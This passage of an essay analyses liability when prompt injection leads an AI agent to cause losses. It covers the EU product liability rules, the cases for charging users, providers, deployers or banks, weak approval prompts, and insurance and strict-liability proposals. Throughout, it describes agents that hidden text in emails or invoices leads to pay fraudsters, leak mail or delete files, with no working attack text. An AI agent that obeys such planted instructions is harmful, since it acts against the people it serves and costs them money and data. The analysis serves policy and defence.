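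A company can avoid liability by proving that the state of scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. A provider would find this difficult to prove because prompt injection is publicly known. The provider also can't avoid liability by showing that the defect arose after release if the cause was software under its control or its failure to supply a necessary security update.

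### What the injured person has to prove

The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. The directive makes this easier in several ways:

1. A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to make the company disclose relevant evidence, which could include the agent's logs.
2. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
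3. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
4. Once there is a proven defect and damage of a kind that it typically causes, the court presumes the causal link.
5. If proof is still excessively difficult because of technical complexity, the claimant needs to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely.

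The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions. The claimant can show that proof is too difficult without explaining how the AI works. This helps claimants a lot after prompt injection, because the provider often holds the only full log and a model may behave differently when someone repeats the task.

### Losses the directive excludes

The directive is much narrower in the losses it covers. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death or injury, damage to property, or loss of data they don't use professionally.

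| What the manipulated agent does | Does the directive cover the loss? |
|---|---|
| Deletes family photos that have no backup | Yes |
| Deletes family photos that the owner can restore for free | Probably not, because there may be no financial loss |
| Deletes files that the owner also uses for work | No |
| Forwards private mail to a stranger | No, although data protection law may allow a separate claim |
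| Signs up for a subscription or pays a fraudster | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| Turns on a smart heater and causes a fire at home | Yes |

Of the three cases at the start, only the deleted photos would clearly qualify under the directive. Its rules on security weaknesses and proof are some of the most helpful, but they don't apply to the leaks and unwanted payments that prompt injection is especially likely to cause. A leak might still qualify if it led to a medically recognised psychological illness, which counts as personal injury.

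### Which assistants the directive will cover

The new rules apply to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The EU first printed the directive with the date 9 December and later corrected it, as Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* explains.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Baird (2026) reported in September that three countries had done so and twelve more had draft laws. The three were Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania, according to LexBlog's *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (2025, since updated). In a country that misses the deadline, people generally can't sue a private company on the directive alone.

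An assistant that was already on the market stays under the 1985 rules, which left it unclear whether software was a product. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) points out that a substantial modification can bring it under the new rules. Where other product safety rules set no threshold, a modification is substantial only if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the existing one or increases the risk.

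An update that lets a mail-reading assistant delete files for the first time would probably increase the risk. But if the provider had foreseen that ability in its first risk assessment, it could argue that the older rules still apply.

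## Arguments for placing responsibility on the user, the provider or others

The law leaves some of these losses with whoever suffers them first. People debating whether it should can easily misunderstand each other because "responsible" can mean several things. It can mean that someone is to blame for acting badly, has a duty to compensate for a loss, or has a duty to take precautions to prevent one.

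Blame and the duty to compensate can fall on different people. A driver who swerves to avoid a child and dents a parked car has done nothing wrong, but should probably still pay for the dent. Similarly, even if a provider takes every reasonable precaution against hidden instructions, people could still disagree about whether it should compensate the customers it failed to protect.

In the invoice example, the fraudster is to blame and owes the £640 back. But fraudsters are hard to find and move money quickly, so in practice the dispute is among people who meant no harm.

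### The user

The argument for leaving the loss with the owner of the business goes roughly like this:

1. The owner chose to use an agent, and chose this one.
2. The owner connected the bank account and let the agent pay bills below £1,000.
3. The owner gets the benefit, in hours saved on paperwork.
4. People who take a risk for their own benefit should bear the cost when it goes wrong.
5. The owner should therefore bear the £640.

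The fourth premise is appealing because someone has to pay for refunds. If the bank pays, it may raise fees for its other customers, including those who never gave an agent access to their accounts.

People knowingly take a risk only if they have some idea what it is, and someone who connects an agent to save time may never have heard of prompt injection. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) similarly argues that negligence is hard to apply to users because it requires foreseeable harm. Negligence may become easier to apply as the dangers of agents become common knowledge.

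The other premises are only partly true. The owner can choose only among the settings the provider offers, and some agents have offered almost none. The provider also benefits, because it collects the subscription fee.

The argument is strongest against an owner who understood the danger and turned down a safer setting. It seems fair for that owner to bear some of the loss, but being imprudent is different from sharing the fraudster's guilt. Someone who leaves a bicycle unlocked isn't partly a thief, although an insurer may refuse to replace it.

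### The provider

The case against the provider starts from what it knows and controls:

1. The provider built an agent that reads strangers' text and acts with its customers' access.
2. It knows that hidden text can redirect the agent, and may have measured how often.
3. It can strengthen the agent for every customer at once.
4. A company that knowingly creates a risk for profit, and can reduce it better than its customers can, should pay for the harm.

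The provider can reply that nobody knows how to remove the vulnerability to prompt injection completely. This is a good defence against blame, since it is unfair to criticise a company for failing to do so. It is a weaker defence against having to pay for losses, because no company has to sell an agent that moves money, and one that considers the remaining risk worth taking can set money aside for the losses.

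California Supreme Court justice Roger Traynor argued in 1944 that a manufacturer can insure against the risk of injury and spread it among the public "as a cost of doing business". *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to most companies that train or deploy AI.

The provider can also correctly reply that it did not decide how much access to grant, but it does decide what the agent may do by default and what the user can see. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that if a developer's design stops users from seeing what an agent's helper programs do, the developer cannot blame users for failing to step in. The same argument seems to apply to an approval prompt that leaves out the account number.

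Sometimes one company supplies the model and another builds the agent around it. They can agree in a contract how to split the cost, and a customer should not have to work out which of them made the mistake.

### The deployer

Suppose an accountancy firm offers its clients an agent. The firm picked the product, set limits that the clients cannot change, and presented itself as an expert on payments, and the clients had good reason to rely on it. The firm should then be responsible to them for losses that tighter limits would have prevented.

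Deployers can set very tight limits on AI agents. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data privacy company. Before each monthly run, the human resources director sets a ceiling on the total transfer. The agent never receives employees' bank details, so hidden text cannot make it leak them.

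Nguyen and colleagues mention another reason to hold deployers responsible, though they don't fully commit to it. If a company had to pay for an employee's mistakes but not for an agent's, it would have a financial reason to replace the employee.

The accountancy firm might object that the provider misled it about the agent's weaknesses. That would give the firm a good claim against the provider, but not a good reason to refuse its clients compensation. The firm has a better case for refusing if a client supplied a wrong list of suppliers. Inside a company, an employee has little reason to bear the loss herself if she connected an agent because her manager told her to.

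### The connected service

A bank handles the payment before the money leaves. It can compare the payment with millions of others, and might notice that several businesses have just started paying the same new account. It can hold an unusual transfer for a few hours, or ask the receiving bank to freeze the money. A party that has the last chance to stop a loss, and can do so cheaply, arguably should stop it or pay for it.

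The case for making the bank responsible is weak in that the bank can notice little, because it usually receives only the payment request. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports on a banking conference where panellists discussed how banks could verify what shoppers had delegated to software. If banks held every payment to a new account, they would catch more fraud but delay many genuine payments.

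The bank also didn't build the agent. In September 2026 a group of banks including NatWest and Bank of America warned that shopping agents could increase fraud, and set out principles for developing these agents, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026). This public warning makes it harder to argue that banks created the danger, though it doesn't excuse a bank from its own checks.

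It therefore seems reasonable to hold a bank responsible for checks it can make, such as comparing the payee's name with the account number, and for acting quickly when a customer reports fraud. A further argument for charging the receiving bank is that it opened the fraudster's account and may be the only party with any record of who the fraudster is.

### Whether clicking "approve" transfers responsibility

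Suppose an agent asks before making a fraudulent payment and the user clicks "approve". The click permits the payment, but it may not make the user responsible for the fraud. A patient who consents to an operation accepts the risks the surgeon explained, but not the risk of a dirty scalpel. An approval transfers responsibility only if the user has the relevant information, understands it, and has a real alternative.

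A confirmation prompt may leave out what the owner most needs to know. For example, "Pay Hill Plumbing £640 to the account ending 0417?" doesn't show that the digits came from an email and differ from the ones the owner used last time.

*Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025), a paper about social robots, argues that informed consent requires people to be able to take in information as well as have it. An owner might read "account number from untrusted content" and not realise that a stranger may have chosen the number.

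If the only alternative to approving the payment is to cancel the job, and the plumber is waiting for the money, the owner will feel pressure to approve. A button that holds the payment while the owner phones the plumber would be a better alternative.

People may not blame a system's designer for leaving them without choices. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had people oversee an AI system that allowed them six, four, two or one possible interventions. The number of options did not affect how responsible participants thought the AI and its developer were. Faas and colleagues recommend that oversight meant to prevent unethical outcomes should give people the knowledge and control that moral responsibility requires.

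Approval in advance is even weaker, because one request can set off many smaller actions across several services. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) suggests requiring authentication for very sensitive decisions instead of a simple yes or no. A fingerprint would prove who approved a payment, but not that the person understood it. The paper also raises the problem of bystanders. If an employee's assistant forwards a client's letter to a stranger, the employee's approval cannot count as the client's consent.

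If approval never transferred responsibility, users would arguably have no reason to read prompts, so some approvals should transfer it. If the prompt showed the old and new account numbers side by side, with an explanation of the danger and an option to hold the payment, an owner who clicked "pay" anyway should probably bear much of the loss.

Most permission prompts fall well short of that. Providers also have evidence that people approve most of the dangerous requests they see, so they cannot reasonably treat the click as their main safeguard. The Frontier Model Forum itself says that prompts users passively click through may create an "illusion of oversight".

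### Blame that falls on the nearest person

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. Blaming that person protects the system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots put the plane into a stall. American news coverage focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but this plane still had the old ones. The controls also didn't let either pilot feel what the other was doing.

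Under the certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as the pilot gets a specified amount of time to take over. A provider could defend an approval prompt in much the same way, by arguing that the harness paused for approval and only the user who clicked was at fault.

In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. A preliminary federal report later found that Uber's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and that the car's built-in safety features were off while that software was driving.

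Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25 radiation machine of the 1980s. It gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to technicians that it had delivered no dose. The technicians could have known about the overdoses only from patients' reports of pain, and the blame went to the manufacturer.

An owner whose agent pays a fraudster under a standing rule is in a position like that of those technicians. An owner who approved the payment is more like the pilots, with some information but too little help using it. Adding a poor approval prompt could therefore shift blame onto the owner while giving them hardly any more control.

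Misplaced blame can also cost people money. Elish points out that people who believe they are at fault may not use their legal rights, and an embarrassed owner might never ask the bank for a refund.

But her examples involve people doing a job, and a customer who picked an agent for convenience had more freedom to do without it. The moral crumple zone is a good reason to check how much control the user really had, but it doesn't show that the user had none.

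Nguyen and colleagues tested whom people blame when they can't blame the AI. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two cases each, from a set of four that included a leaked manuscript and deleted business data. The participants divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. About 36% gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. The researchers then told all the participants that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the blame again.

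Three participants started with the same division but ended up with different ones:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| First participant, second time | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second participant, second time | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Third participant, second time | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The first participant moved all the AI's share to the company. The second kept everyone else's shares in roughly the same proportions. The third took blame away from the company and gave more to the victim and the user.

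In 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI (73%), the victim, the user or both received a larger share the second time. Often the increase was only the proportional adjustment that the second participant made. In 26 of 95 judgments (27%), the victim or user received more than that adjustment would explain. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) similarly found that people shifted responsibility from the AI to the human member of a team.

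The victim and the user were different people in Nguyen and colleagues' cases. The owner in the invoice example is both, so might be blamed in both roles. These instincts are a reason to be cautious about letting a jury divide the blame entirely by its sense of fairness, though they don't show who deserves it.

### The cheapest cost avoider

Economists and lawyers have another approach, which is to place responsibility on whoever could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. The Federalist Society's *Best Cost Avoider* credits the idea to the legal scholar Guido Calabresi and his book *The Costs of Accidents*. Making that party pay for the harm gives it a financial reason to prevent such harm.

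Suppose, for illustration, that a provider has a million users, each with a 0.1% chance per year of losing £800 to prompt injection. About 1,000 users would then lose a total of £800,000 a year. The provider could add a check that costs £300,000 a year and stops three quarters of the losses. Or each user could carefully inspect every payment, which would take time worth £2 a year. Assume, generously, that this would stop all the losses.

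| Precaution | Cost of the precaution | Remaining losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £0 | £800,000 | £800,000 |
| Provider's check | £300,000 | £200,000 | £500,000 |
| Vigilance by every user | £2,000,000 | £0 | £2,000,000 |

The provider is the cheapest cost avoider here. If users bore the losses, each would expect to lose 80p a year, so it would not make sense for them to spend £2 on avoiding the loss. If the provider bore them, it would save money by adding the check. Its total cost would then be 50p per user, which it could add to the price.

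In principle, users who bore the losses could each pay the provider 30p to add the check. But they would need to know how large the risk was and which provider had better protection, and few people do.

The answer changes if users differ in ways the provider can't observe. Suppose 100,000 of the users let their agents pay any account and suffer 900 of the 1,000 losses. Only they know whether they need such broad access. Each could eliminate the risk by restricting the agent to saved accounts, an inconvenience equivalent to £2 a year.

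Each of these users expects to lose £7.20 a year, so the restriction is worth its £2 cost. If they all adopted it, they would spend £200,000, and everyone else would still lose £80,000. The total of £280,000 is well below the £500,000 cost of the provider's check. These users are now the cheapest cost avoiders, and a promise to refund every loss would remove their financial reason to restrict the agent.

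This depends on users knowing that their risk is nine times the average. The provider could also make saved accounts the default, so that users who don't need broader access would be safe without doing anything. If the provider had already added its check, a user with broad access would expect to lose only £1.80 a year, and the restriction would no longer be worth £2.

Courts rarely have figures like these. *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (Calabresi and Hirschoff, 1972) proposes a test that doesn't require them. A court would ask which party was better placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the answer. That party is nearly always the provider when the issue is the agent's resistance to hidden text, but it could be a well-informed user when the issue is how much access to grant.

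This approach can seem unfair because the cheapest cost avoider may be blameless. It also doesn't help the people who still lose money. Even with the provider's check, 250 users would each lose £800 a year, unless somebody spread the £200,000 total across all users at 20p each.

### How the main proposals differ

**Shared responsibility.** The Frontier Model Forum's brief divides the work of prevention by what each party controls. This division is sensible, but the brief gives no rule for assigning a loss that occurs when every party has done its part or when two have not.

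**Singapore's framework.** Singapore launched its framework for organisations that deploy agents in January 2026 and has since updated it. IMDA's main principle is that these organisations, and the people who oversee the agents, remain accountable for what the agents do. It recommends that they:

- settle security and data protection duties in contracts with their suppliers
- reduce an agent's access if the supplier's controls are inadequate
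- require human approval for irreversible actions, including payments
- tell users what they are responsible for and whom to contact if something goes wrong

IMDA also suggests tracking how often reviewers reject an agent's actions and how quickly they decide, because few rejections may be a sign of rubber-stamping.

Compliance with Singapore's framework for AI agents is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for their agents, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. The framework also covers organisations that use someone else's agent. The small business would therefore be accountable, even though it bought the agent ready-made. A business with three employees has little chance of negotiating a contract with a large AI company.

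Liability could be capped so that the user pays the first £50 of any loss and the bank pays the rest, much as under existing rules for stolen cards. This would protect people from ruin and leave them a small reason to be careful. In the invented example, though, a user with broad access would expect to pay only 45p a year, which is too little to make restricting the agent worth £2. The cap would have to exceed about £222 to change that, and losing that much could be serious for a poor household. A higher cap only for users who knowingly turned off a safe default might work better.

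Under **strict provider liability**, the provider would pay even if it had been careful. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) argues that strict liability would stop companies from using an agent's autonomy to avoid liability, and would place responsibility on "the humans who configure the operational parameters". Those humans could include a user who sets a spending limit, so the principle doesn't clearly make the provider responsible.

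An article from the Cato Institute, a US think tank, similarly proposes making car manufacturers pay for accidents because they are best placed to reduce and insure the costs, whereas drivers and courts are badly equipped to weigh those costs against the benefits. Users of AI agents are in a similar position to drivers, since they can't inspect the model. However, prompt injection involves a third party giving the agent new instructions, which carmakers don't usually have to deal with.

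Strict liability would attract false claims. An owner could have a friend send an invoice with hidden text, then share the refund. Strict liability could also make providers cautious. *The Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for agents that transact over a blockchain, predicts that people or companies with full liability for an agent would control it tightly and limit what it can do. Such limits might be desirable for an agent that moves other people's money.

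*The Agent Economy* also considers making every agent carry liability insurance. The insurer would pay the victim first, then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault or from a deposit set aside for the agent. The paper recommends starting with liability for the agent's creator or operator and moving gradually towards insurance and deposits.

The main advantage of no-fault insurance is that victims would not have to wait for someone to prove who was at fault. Insurers could also charge less for agents with narrower access, which would give users a reason to restrict them. But insurers have little experience of these losses, and a single piece of hidden text that works on a popular model could cause losses for thousands of customers on the same day.

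### Four versions of the invoice

The same £640 loss could come about in different ways:

- **Missing warning.** The provider left out a warning about changed account numbers that most of its competitors include.
- **Owner's choice.** The owner read a clear explanation of the danger and turned off a limit that allowed payments only to saved accounts.
- **Firm's setting.** An accountancy firm turned off that limit for all its clients, who could not turn it back on.
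- **Missed check.** The bank skipped its usual name check, which would have exposed the fraudster's account.

The table assumes a £50 cap with the bank paying the rest, a strict liability rule that lets the provider recover money from others at fault, and insurance that covers the full loss. Singapore's framework assigns accountability but does not set payments. The Forum's brief would not determine how to divide the money in any of the four cases, but it would suggest whose precautions to examine.

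| Version | Singapore's framework | Capped user liability | Strict provider liability | Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing warning | Owner's business is accountable, and may have a contract claim against the provider | Owner £50, bank £590 | Provider £640 | Insurer £640, then claims from the provider |
| Owner's choice | Owner's business is accountable | Owner £50, bank £590 | Provider £640 | Insurer £640, with only the fraudster to claim from |
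| Firm's setting | Accountancy firm is accountable to its client | Client £50, bank £590 | Provider £640, then claims from the firm | Insurer £640, then claims from the firm |
| Missed check | Owner's business is accountable, and may have a claim against the bank | Owner £50, bank £590 | Provider £640, then claims from the bank | Insurer £640, then claims from the bank |

The cap gives the same result every time, which seems hard on the bank when the provider left out an ordinary warning. Strict liability seems too generous to the owner who knowingly turned off the limit. A rule could reduce the refund in that case, perhaps by half, so that the owner and the provider each paid £320.

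Insurance comes closest to charging the party at fault, but only if someone can prove what went wrong. Having an expert examine the agent's logs could easily cost more than £640, but an insurer with several hundred similar claims could pay for one investigation and use the result in all of them.
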